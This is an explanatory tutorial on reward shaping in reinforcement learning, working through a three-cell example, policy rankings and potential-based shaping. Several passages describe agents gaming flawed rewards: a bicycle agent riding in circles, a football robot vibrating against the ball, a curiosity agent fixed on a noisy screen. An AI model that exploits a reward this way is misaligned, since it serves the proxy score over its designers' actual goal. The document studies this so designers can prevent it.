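# Reward shaping: comparing true and shaped return, and the changes to a reward that keep the ranking of policies

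## Rewards, returns and rankings of policies

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer starts with a reward that measures success at the task and adds further reward to speed up learning. A robot that has to reach a door might receive a small reward for every step that brings it closer. Such additions often help, but they can also change which behaviour scores best, so that the robot's score keeps rising during training while it gets worse at the task. To tell a harmless addition from a harmful one, the designer has to compare how the robot's possible behaviours rank with and without the addition.

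### States, policies and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward. The move from one state to the next is called a transition, and it may be random. For example, a robot that tries to go north may slip and go east. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) specifies such a process by its states, actions, transition probabilities, starting-state probabilities, reward function R(s, a, s′) and discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

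A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Always turn left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every junction". An agent that follows a policy produces a sequence of transitions, and the return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first transition, as 0.9 on the second and as about 0.35 on the eleventh. Because the weights shrink geometrically, the sum stays finite even if the agent never stops. Many tasks do end, and the model represents this with terminal states. A terminal state leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so the same infinite sum also covers a game that ends after two moves. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state.

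The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so its value function V(s) is defined as the expected return from state s onwards. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which makes small cases easy to work out by hand. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its value averaged over the starting states. J cannot be observed directly, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the mean return of a sample of episodes is an unbiased estimate of it.

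### A task with three cells

Cells A, B and G lie in a row. The agent starts in A, and G is terminal. Entering G pays 1, every other transition pays 0, and γ = 0.9. In A the agent can stay or move right; in B it can move left or right. Moves never fail. Four policies for this task behave quite differently:

| Policy | In A | In B | Value of B | Value of A, which is J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | right | right | 1.000 | 0.900 |
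| Wandering | right | right or left, probability 1/2 each | 0.840 | 0.756 |
| Hesitant | right with probability 0.05, otherwise stay | right | 1.000 | 0.310 |
| Looping | right | left | 0 | 0 |

Direct involves no chance. Its first move, from A to B, gives a reward of 0. Its second, from B to G, gives a reward of 1, which is weighted by 0.9, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.900.

Let a and b denote the values of A and B under Wandering. From A the agent always goes to B and earns nothing on the way, so a = 0.9b. From B it enters G half the time and collects 1. The other half of the time it returns to A and earns no immediate reward, but has a discounted future value of 0.9a, so b = 0.5 + 0.45a. Substituting 0.9b for a gives b = 0.5 + 0.405b, so b = 0.5/0.595 = 0.840 and a = 0.9 × 0.840 = 0.756.

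Averaging the return over all possible episodes gives the same answer. The episode ends after two moves with probability 1/2, for a return of 0.9; after four with probability 1/4, for a return of 0.729; after six with probability 1/8, for a return of 0.590; and so on. Weighting each return by its probability gives 0.450 + 0.182 + 0.074 + …, which sums to 0.756.

Hesitant always reaches G eventually, but it takes 20 steps on average to leave A, and discounting removes most of the reward. Its expected return from A satisfies a = 0.05 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9a, so a = 0.045/0.145 = 0.310. Looping alternates between A and B forever and earns no reward.

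These four are points in a continuum. If p is the probability of moving right in A and q the probability of moving right in B, the same algebra gives every policy's expected return at once:

J = 0.9pq / (1 − 0.9(1 − p) − 0.81p(1 − q))

### The ranking and its top

J assigns a number to every policy, so it also ranks them, with ties allowed. This ranking is the policy ordering. An optimal policy is one that no other policy ranks above, so the optimal policies are only the top of the ordering. In the three-cell task, Direct ranks first, Wandering some way below it, and Hesitant much lower still. Looping ties for last with every other policy that never reaches G.

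The order of the lower-ranked policies matters because training seldom ends with the best policy. Time runs out, or the agent's approximation of the value function is too coarse, and the designer deploys whatever policy the agent has reached. If a change to the reward left Direct in first place but moved Hesitant above Wandering, checking only the best policy would not reveal the difference. But an agent that stopped short of the best policy could end up with Hesitant instead of Wandering, and so get less than half the expected return.

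The ordering also depends on the starting state and the discount. Wandering has a higher expected return than Hesitant from A (0.756 against 0.310), but a lower one from B (0.840 against 1.000), because Hesitant hesitates only in A. Neither policy is better from every state, so J can rank them only because the task fixes where the agent starts. With γ = 1, every policy that has some chance of moving right in both cells eventually reaches G and has an expected return of exactly 1, so Direct, Wandering and Hesitant would tie. Knox and colleagues regard this undiscounted return as the generally accepted way to specify a task with episodes, and treat discounting, which is nearly universal, as an aid to the learning algorithm.

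Designers often judge a finished policy by a task metric rather than by return. A task metric is a score of whole episodes, such as success or failure, used to evaluate learned policies but not to train them. One example is whether the policy reaches G within ten moves. Direct scores 100% on this metric, Wandering 97%, Hesitant 37% and Looping 0%. Here the metric ranks the policies in the same order as J, but in general the two rankings can differ.

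### Sparse rewards and shaping rewards

The true reward measures what the designer wants achieved, without anything added to help learning. It is often sparse, meaning that it is zero on nearly every transition, mostly because people can define success much more easily than they can grade progress towards it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical case of a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Driving is similar, since much of a trip's value depends on whether the car arrives.

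The usual learning methods have to find such a reward by chance, which, as *DISCOVER* (2025) notes, becomes exceedingly unlikely when the task is long. Until the first success, every episode returns 0, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another. In the three-cell task, an agent that picks its actions by tossing a coin enters G after only 6 steps on average. If the corridor is longer and G is n moves from the start, the average is n(n + 1) steps, or 10,100 for n = 100. If each wrong move also sends the agent back to the start, the average is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2, which exceeds two million at n = 20. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that mostly follow their current best guess and occasionally act at random, which are unlikely to find a long and specific path in reasonable time.

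A similar problem arises in training language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 14 billion parameters on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same bug and reinforces the better ones. In nearly every group, all the attempts received zero reward, so there was no better attempt to reinforce and the update was zero. The engineers had already made the training run stable, but the model still gained no new bug-fixing ability. Even a successful attempt would have been hard to learn from, because a single reward at the end does not show which of about ten commands mattered.

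How often the agent succeeds before training seems to matter more than the form of the reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure on a video-generating model. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The two puzzles also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But a similar contrast appears in MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), the agent reliably found the goal from a sparse reward alone when the valley was shallow.

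Counting rewarded transitions is therefore a poor way to judge difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) gives the example of a small environment in which 3 of 101 transitions are rewarded. Deleting up to four unrewarded transitions makes the reward less sparse by this measure, but a randomly moving agent then reaches the exit less often because the deleted transitions were useful routes.

A shaping reward is extra reward that the designer adds only to guide or speed up learning. (In animal training, "shaping" means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour, but most reinforcement-learning researchers use it in the narrower sense above.) The classic treatment is *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). In the notation of Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on that paper, the agent trains on R′ = R + F, where R is the true reward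 and F is the shaping reward. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same.

Each episode has a true return, which is the discounted sum of R alone, and a shaped return, which is the discounted sum of R + F. Policies can be ranked by the expected value of either one. The best policies are the same in both rankings for some choices of F, including the differences of a potential function that Ng and colleagues studied, but they may differ for an arbitrary F.

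In practice, R and F can be hard to tell apart. Knox and colleagues observe that when nobody has written down the true objective, as in driving, whether a term measures an outcome or is a hint about how to reach it is partly a matter of judgement.

### Two things called overfitting

Two different failures are called overfitting, and they need different remedies. In over-optimisation, one of these failures, the reward stays fixed and training adjusts the policy so that the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls. Suppose the designer of the three-cell task also gave the agent a large enough reward for each arrival in B that Looping collected more in total than Direct. An agent that started with Direct could then improve its shaped return by switching to Looping, which would reduce its true return from 0.900 to 0. A stronger learning algorithm would only make the switch sooner.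 Knox and colleagues describe the general pattern for rewards that merely correlate with good performance, where strong optimisation can increase the rewarded feature while causing large losses elsewhere.

Reward-design overfitting can occur when a designer trains an agent, looks at the result, changes the reward function, and repeats this until the agent does well. The final reward may suit only the learning context the designer used, meaning the learning algorithm together with its settings and environment. Booth and colleagues compare this to a machine learning model that fits its training data closely but fails on new data, with the reward function corresponding to the model and the learning contexts to the data. The agent may do very well on the true task in the context where the designer tested it, but poorly when someone uses the same reward with another algorithm or learning rate,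 or trains for longer.

Either failure can occur without the other. The reward for arriving in B would lead any algorithm that maximises the shaped return to the wrong policy, even with little tuning. A reward can also have the same optimal policies as the true reward but train well at only one learning rate. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists misalignment by shaping and misalignment by trial-and-error design as separate topics. A designer who records the true and shaped returns during a training run can catch over-optimisation as it happens, but reward-design overfitting shows up only when someone trains again in a different learning context.

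## How an added reward can change what the agent learns to do

A shaping reward changes what the agent learns when another behaviour earns more of it than the intended behaviour does, and the difference is larger than the true reward lost. In the three-cell task, simple algebra gives the exact bonus size at which this happens.

### A bonus for every step forward

Suppose the designer adds a bonus b for each step towards the goal, from A to B and from B to G, and no penalty for stepping back from B to A. Direct earns b on its first move and 1 + b on its second, for a shaped return of b + 0.9(1 + b) = 0.9 + 1.9b. Looping never enters G, but it earns the bonus on every other move, starting with the first. Its shaped return is b(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = b/0.19, or about 5.26b.

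Wandering also gains from the free step back, since each return to A lets it earn the first bonus again. Its two Bellman equations become V(A) = b + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 0.5(1 + b) + 0.45V(A), so V(A) = (0.45 + 1.45b)/0.595. Hesitant earns the same fraction of Direct's return as before, about 0.345. The table compares a small bonus with a large one:

| Policy | True return | Shaped return, b = 0.1 | Shaped return, b = 0.5 |
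|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.85 |
| Wandering | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| Hesitant | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Looping | 0 | 0.53 | 2.63 |

With b = 0.5, the policy that never reaches the goal ranks first, and the one that goes straight there ranks third.

The optimal policy changes at the value of b where moving left and moving right from B are worth the same. Moving right is worth 1 + b and ends the episode. Moving left earns no immediate reward but returns the agent to A, where looping is worth b/0.19, so the move is worth 0.9b/0.19 ≈ 4.74b. The two are equal when 3.74b = 1, which gives b ≈ 0.268. Direct is optimal below that value, and Looping is optimal above it. No other policy needs checking, because staying in A earns nothing and mixing left and right in B cannot beat the better of the two moves.

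Above the threshold, over-optimisation can happen gradually. With b = 0.5, every small increase in the probability of turning left in B raises the shaped return and lowers the true return, so an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps can go all the way from Direct to Looping.

A longer corridor has the same threshold, because the choice in the last cell before G is still between 1 + b and 4.74b. If the bonus exceeds that threshold, the best policy under the shaped reward is to walk the whole corridor and then step back and forth one step from the goal. Someone tracking the agent's average distance from G would see good progress until the agent reached that last cell.

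The threshold depends strongly on the discount factor γ and equals (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1). At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.021, so a bonus of 1/48 of the goal reward is already too large. If γ is below about 0.62, the agent discounts later laps so heavily that no bonus makes looping optimal. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted can therefore turn a harmless bonus into a harmful one without changing the reward function.

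### Cycles and the length of episodes

The same reasoning applies to any cycle. Suppose a lap takes k moves, earns no true reward, and collects shaping rewards with a discounted sum of c. Repeating the lap forever gives a discounted return of c/(1 − γᵏ). If this exceeds the most the agent could collect by leaving the cycle, circling is better for it than finishing the task. Even a small c can be enough, because the agent collects it on every lap but can reach the goal only once.

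One remedy is to give a penalty of b for stepping from B back to A. A lap in the three-cell task then collects b − 0.9b = 0.1b, and looping forever is worth 0.53b, which is always less than Direct's 0.9 + 1.9b. Wiewiora (2003) points out that shaping by differences of a potential function applies this remedy systematically, since no cycle of states then yields a net benefit from the shaping.

This can also happen without the agent moving in a circle. A robot with a bonus for picking up a tool could pick it up, drop it and pick it up again. Bonuses for curiosity have a similar weakness. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Burda and colleagues in which the agent earned extra reward for visiting places where it predicted events badly. The experimenters put a screen of flashing random images in a simulated maze,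 and the agent became stuck watching it because random images never become predictable. The paper also cites a programmer who met the same problem by accident while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the noise came from animated bushes.

Adding even a constant reward can change the ranking of policies if the agent has some control over when the episode ends. If the agent in the three-cell task receives an extra 0.2 for every transition until it reaches G, staying in A forever has a return of 0.2/0.1 = 2, while Direct has a return of 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.28. Any constant above about 0.11 makes staying in A better than Direct, because the agent stops receiving the constant once it enters G.

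A constant penalty instead favours short episodes. Designers use one to make an agent finish quickly, and in the three-cell task it doesn't change which policy is best. It can do so if the task also has a pit next to A that ends the episode with no true reward. Falling in takes one move and reaching G takes two, so a penalty above 1 per move makes the pit the better choice. If G is eleven moves away, a penalty of 0.06 is enough. A constant adds the same amount to every policy, and so preserves their ranking, only when every episode has the same length.

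### A bicycle and a football robot

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of a rewarded cycle. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The encyclopedia article *Reward hacking* quotes the paper's account of the first experiments, in which the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

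This is the three-cell bonus on a larger scale. On half of each lap the bicycle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and earns reward, and on the other half it loses the same distance for free. The physics made matters worse, since Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle. Circling therefore also solved the balancing problem, which may be why the agent found it so early. (Some later retellings, including the one by Forbes and colleagues, have the bicycle making small circles near the goal.)

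The second case is about a robot that played football, a story Forbes and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper. The designers wanted the robot to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball, which a player has to do before scoring. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the accumulated reward for touches outweighed the reward for scoring, so the robot never tried to score. The slides also mention that the two rewards are hard to balance.

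If the robot touches the ball on every second step and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of its touch rewards is about 50 times the reward for a single touch. Even if the robot could score immediately and end the episode, it would do better to keep vibrating unless the reward for a goal was at least that large. A designer might reasonably think a goal reward worth ten touches was generous, but it would be too small to make scoring the better choice.

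Ng and colleagues traced some of these "bugs" to shaping rewards that are not differences of a potential function. Both stories are anecdotes about early experiments, so we can't infer from them how often shaping goes wrong. They do show that learning algorithms of the 1990s could already find such cycles.

### Shaped rewards in driving research

Knox and colleagues' review of reinforcement learning for driving is the best evidence of how common unguarded shaping is. They collected 19 publications, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and judged that 13 clearly used shaping and 2 more arguably did. Some of the rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, to overtake, or to steer straight at all times. One penalised changing lanes. Each encourages behaviour that is usually part of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes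 also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues examined 10 of the publications in detail, often by writing to the authors, and 8 of these were among the 13 with clear shaping. None of the 8 explained which part of the reward was the true reward and which part was there to help learning, or discussed whether the shaping left the optimal policies unchanged. Only two acknowledged that they used shaping, and only one of those, by Jaritz and colleagues, mentioned a drawback. The cars in that paper did not take the best line round a racetrack, partly because their reward function encouraged them to stay in the middle of it.

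Most of the 8 also judged their finished policies by a measure other than return. If a trained car collides often, a reader then can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or maximised a reward that favoured a policy that collides. More training should help in the first case but could make things worse in the second.

These counts cover a single field, rest partly on judgements about what counts as shaping, and include shaped rewards whether or not the shaping damaged the policy. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, though they suspect this is because the designers had already removed the obvious ones by trial and error. Problems that remain after such adjustment are likely to be subtler, like the racing cars' tendency to stay near the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues dislike calling the exploitation of loopholes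 "reward hacking" because the term implies the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning but also lower the best performance the agent can reach, without the designer noticing. A car with a reward for keeping to the centre may soon learn to get round the track, while a car with only the true reward is still crashing at the first bend. Anyone who compares the two at that stage will conclude that the shaping worked, and it did speed up learning. But further training makes the first car better at keeping to the centre, and its lap times stop improving once any faster line would lose it too much shaping reward. The limit on its performance is the true return of whichever policy ranks first under the shaped reward, and a comparison early in training does not reveal that limit.

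### Trading one reward for another

An agent that gives up some of a true objective for a shaping term can raise its training score while the total of its true objectives falls. True objectives can also conflict with each other. For example, a car that should save fuel and avoid collisions will sometimes have to choose between the two. But Knox and colleagues argue that giving up some of one true objective for more of another can raise the total, which is what the designer wants.

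Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000, and a car can remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of one by accelerating into the next lane, which uses fuel and reduces the reward by 0.05. Removing the risk is worth 10 in expected return, so the car should change lanes, and an agent trained on the true reward will learn to do so. If the designer adds a shaping penalty of 20 for changing lanes, the move has a net value of −10.05 under the shaped reward. The agent then learns to stay in its lane and loses 9.95 in expected true return each time. The fuel penalty alone could cause this error only if the designer gave it the wrong weight, but weighting a true objective badly can do just as much damage as adding a shaping term.

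For this reason, the standard textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes and not the methods of achieving them. Knox and colleagues cite Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good behaviour should build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. This gives the agent a head start without changing the reward.

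### When a plain bonus is reasonable

Following that advice strictly can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, as in the long corridors where random moves hardly ever reach the goal. An imperfect policy that works is more useful than a perfect objective that no algorithm can optimise. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) says the alternatives to shaping for complex problems are an overly simplified model of the task or a large amount of training experience. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, say that well-designed shaping can make learning significantly faster, but warn that naive shaping can conflict with the desired behaviour and make it erratic. Forbes and colleagues cite a well-known success in which shaping played a part, an agent for the team video game Dota 2.

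A plain bonus can also be safe if it is small. With b = 0.1 in the three-cell task, Direct still ranks first by a clear margin, and an agent that trains to the end will learn it. But it is hard to know that 0.1 is small enough. The calculation above uses the value of the goal, the value of looping and the discount factor, and working these out for a real task would mean solving much of the problem that reinforcement learning is meant to solve.

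Many designers therefore set the size of the bonus by experiment. According to Forbes and colleagues, the usual method is to multiply the bonus by a constant and reduce the constant until the bad behaviour disappears. They object that a smaller bonus may also help less and that the method does not in general guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. In their gridworld tests, an unmodified bonus could lead the agent to settle on a suboptimal policy.

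A bonus that passes this test can still change the ranking of the policies below the best one. At b = 0.1, Looping has a shaped return of 0.53 and Hesitant has 0.38, although Hesitant always reaches the goal eventually and Looping never does. Looping ranks above Hesitant once b exceeds about 0.07, which is about a quarter of the bonus needed to displace Direct as the best policy. If training stops early, the agent may end up with a policy that never finishes the task, even though the best policy has not changed.

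Another option is to use the bonus only at the start. Knox and colleagues suggest something like this for collisions, where a heavy penalty can teach a beginner that not driving is safest. The penalty could start small and grow to its true weight as the car improves, after which the agent trains on the true reward alone. Forbes and colleagues describe a method by Behboudian and colleagues that gradually shrinks a shaping reward to zero. This could work well in the long corridor. An agent that has learned to rock back and forth beside G needs only one exploratory step to discover the goal, and once the bonus is gone, turning back no longer earns a reward. The designer still has to keep the bonus long enough for it to help, but remove it early enough for the agent to unlearn the habit.

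## Shaping by differences of a potential function

A designer who has to withdraw a bonus before the agent gets used to it needs good timing. In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues describe a kind of shaping reward that can stay in place for the whole of training without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, usually an estimate of how promising the state is, and adds to each transition the reward

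F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping changes the reward using a potential function Φ. On each move, it adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus, who published it in 1975 as a "transformation method" for decision problems, long before reinforcement-learning researchers took up the idea.

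In the three-cell task, let Φ(A) = 0.2, Φ(B) = 0.6 and Φ(G) = 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

| Transition | γΦ(next state) | Φ(current state) | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| B to A | 0.18 | 0.6 | −0.42 |
| B to G | 0 | 0.6 | −0.60 |
| Staying in A | 0.18 | 0.2 | −0.02 |

The agent gains by moving towards the goal and loses more by stepping back. It also loses 0.6 on entering G, which takes back what it received earlier for reaching B. The designer wants the agent to enter G, and the agent still collects the true reward of 1 on that move.

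### The telescoping sum

Consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends after T moves. Its shaping rewards have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contributes −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. In the same way γ²Φ(s₂) appears once with each sign, and so does the potential of every later state except the last. What remains is

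γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the episode ends in a terminal state with potential 0, the first term is 0. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 as T grows, and so does the first term as long as Φ is bounded, which it always is when there are finitely many states. Either way, shaping changes the return of the episode by −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does.

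Averaging over episodes shows that a policy's expected shaped return equals its expected true return minus the mean of Φ over the starting states. The task determines the distribution of starting states, so this mean is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of all policies, including those far from the best.

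The three-cell task always starts in A, so every return should fall by Φ(A) = 0.2:

| Policy | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Wandering | 0.756 | 0.556 |
| Hesitant | 0.310 | 0.110 |
| Looping | 0 | −0.200 |

Two of these can be checked by hand. Direct earns 0.34 on its first move and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on its second, so its shaped return is 0.34 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.70. Looping earns 0.34 and then −0.42 on each lap, for a discounted sum of 0.34 − 0.9 × 0.42 = −0.038. Repeating the lap forever gives −0.038/(1 − 0.9²) = −0.2.

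Potential shaping preserves the differences in return between policies as well as their order. Wandering trails Direct by 0.144 in both columns. As the course notes point out, a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is therefore equally close to optimal under the other. This matters to a designer who expects to stop training early. The plain bonus of 0.1 in the previous section kept Direct first but moved Looping above Hesitant, which potential shaping can't do.

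Klassen's slides prove the theorem state by state, using the Bellman equation. For any policy, shaping lowers the value of a state s by Φ(s), and lowers the value of each action available there by the same amount. In B, moving right is worth 1, while stepping back to A and then following Direct is worth 0.81. With shaping, the two options are worth 0.40 and 0.21, so moving right is still better by 0.19.

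Nothing in the argument requires Φ to be a good estimate. If the designer swaps the two potentials by mistake, so that Φ(A) = 0.6 and Φ(B) = 0.2, the agent loses 0.42 for moving towards the goal and gains 0.34 for stepping back. All four returns now fall by 0.6, and the ranking is still the same. Such a potential may slow the agent down, since, as Wiewiora showed, potential shaping amounts to starting the agent with Φ as its initial value estimates. But it cannot make a worse policy the best one. (Φ does have to stay fixed during training in this proof, an assumption that Devlin and Kudenko later relaxed.)

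### Positive rewards on a cycle

Potential shaping can reward an agent for standing still. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, as is common, and the agent waits ten cells away with γ = 0.9. At every step it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which looks like the bicycle problem again.

The agent that waits forever collects a discounted total of 10 from these shaping rewards. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 10, because both sums telescope to −Φ(first state), and it gets the true reward as well. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single transitions on a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping, because the total shaping reward is the same for every policy.

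The cancellation depends on the factor γ in front of Φ(s′), which a designer can easily leave out. Suppose Φ(A) = 0.6 and Φ(B) = 1.8, and the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Direct then has a shaped return of 1.2 + 0.9 × (1 − 1.8) = 0.48. A lap between A and B earns 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.12, so Looping has a shaped return of 0.12/0.19 = 0.63 and ranks above Direct. With the factor restored, both returns are 0.6 below their true values, at 0.30 for Direct and −0.60 for Looping.

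Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains the role of γ by counting the expected number of visits a policy makes to each state, with later visits discounted as usual. Shaping adds γ times a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the potential when the agent leaves. The departure comes one step after the arrival, so it is discounted by one more factor of γ, and the two amounts cancel. Only the first departure of an episode has no arrival before it, which leaves −Φ(first state). Without the γ on arrivals, the amounts don't cancel, and the total depends on how often the policy visits each state. Grześ adds that a designer who uses another formula has to fit it to the task's transition probabilities to keep the policies the same.

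### The potential of a terminal state

The proof assumed that terminal states have a potential of 0. A formula for Φ will usually give them some other value unless the designer explicitly sets it to 0. If the value isn't 0, the term γᵀΦ(last state) stays in the sum, and the policy influences it by affecting where and when the episode ends.

Suppose there is a second terminal state X next to A, and entering it gives no true reward, so leaving through X has a true return of 0. If a faulty potential gives X a value of 1.2, perhaps because it measures how close the agent is to any exit, entering X earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.88 and ends the episode. Direct still has a shaped return of 0.70, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to leave at once through X. Any value of Φ(X) above 1 has this effect. With Φ(X) = 0, leaving through X has a shaped return of −0.2 and ties with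 Looping, as it should.

In Grześ's example, one exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From the state next to both, the shaped return is 1,000γ for the worse exit and 100 + 10γ for the better one, leaving out the current state's potential, which is subtracted from both. The agent prefers the worse exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, so almost any discount factor used in practice would produce the wrong policy.

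This is consistent with the proof for endless episodes, which sets no condition on terminal states, because in that version the agent stays in the terminal state forever and the shaping continues there. Each further step in X would give a shaping reward of −0.12. These rewards have a discounted sum of −1.08, which would lower the return from 0.88 to −0.20. Training software normally stops the episode when the agent enters X, so the agent never receives them. Grześ notes that the 1999 paper left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of goal states, where no moves happen, and did not address the potential of the goal itself, which enters the reward for the move into the goal.

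The constant reward of 0.2 per transition in the previous section was another case of the same mistake. It equals potential shaping with Φ = −2 in every state, since 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. If G had a potential of 0, every policy's return would rise by 2. Because G also has a potential of −2, an agent that stays in A forever gains the full 2, but Direct gains only 2 − 0.81 × 2 = 0.38. Staying in A therefore has a higher shaped return than Direct, 2 compared with 1.28, as before.

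Without discounting, the condition is weaker. Grześ shows that if every episode ends in a goal state, all goals may share any potential C, because each episode then receives the same extra C. With γ below 1, the extra amount is γᵀC, which is larger for shorter episodes if C is positive, so the safe value of C is 0.

Grześ had earlier proposed a different repair, in which the agent receives no shaping reward on its last move. Grześ withdrew this proposal in the 2017 paper because the potential of the state before the exit can then cause the same problem. Suppose a cell C with a potential of 1.8 lies between A and X. Under the earlier rule, going from A through C to X earns 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.42 on the first move and nothing on the second. Direct earns 0.34 + 0.9 = 1.24, so the agent again prefers the worthless exit.

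The condition also applies to episodes that stop because of a time limit. The state where the program stops the episode counts as terminal, even if the agent could have continued from there. Suppose the designer stops every episode of the three-cell task after three moves. Looping is then in B, and the sum contains 0.729 × 0.6 = 0.44 that no later move cancels. Looping's shaped return rises to 0.24. Hesitant, which is usually still in A after three moves, has a shaped return of 0.03. Looping now ranks above Hesitant, although within the time limit Hesitant has a true return of 0.08 and Looping has a true return of 0.

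The remedy is to set the potential to 0 for whichever state ends the episode. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. The course notes do the equivalent by subtracting the last state's potential from the agent's reward at the end. Bahrpeyma warns that when a program learns the potential during training, the designer has to enforce the zero explicitly, because the learning process does not guarantee it.

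### The converse and its quantifiers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward F is not a difference of potentials, there are transition probabilities and a true reward R, which can depend on F, for which some policy that is optimal under R + F is not optimal under R.

The bonus of 0.1 for each step forward leaves Direct the best policy when the goal reward is 1, but not when it is 0.3. With a goal reward of 0.3, Direct has a shaped return of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and Looping has 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. The two tasks have the same transitions and bonus, and differ only in the true reward. A difference of potentials would have kept the ranking of policies in both.

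The idea behind the theorem is fairly simple. Suppose all endless routes from any given state collected the same discounted total of shaping rewards, and write S(s) for that total. Then S(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γS(s′) for every transition. Setting Φ = −S turns this into F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so F is a difference of potentials. Any other F must therefore have two routes from some state whose totals differ by an amount d. The adversary builds a task in which the agent chooses between these routes, and attaches a true reward worth d/2 to the one that collects less shaping. The true reward favours that route, while the shaped reward favours the other by d/2. (A full proof needs more care, because a route may require different actions on different visits to the same state, and no fixed policy can follow it.)

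Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends only on where the climber starts and finishes. They also derive a test that needs only routes of two moves. If F is a difference of potentials, any two such routes with the same first and last states must give the same discounted total. In the three-cell task, an agent can get from A back to A by staying put twice or by going to B and returning. With the potentials in the table above, both routes give −0.038. With the plain bonus, the first gives 0 and the second gives b, so the bonus fails the test. If any two moves from the same state can always be followed by moves that meet in a common state, a reward that passes the test for every such pair of routes is a difference of potentials.

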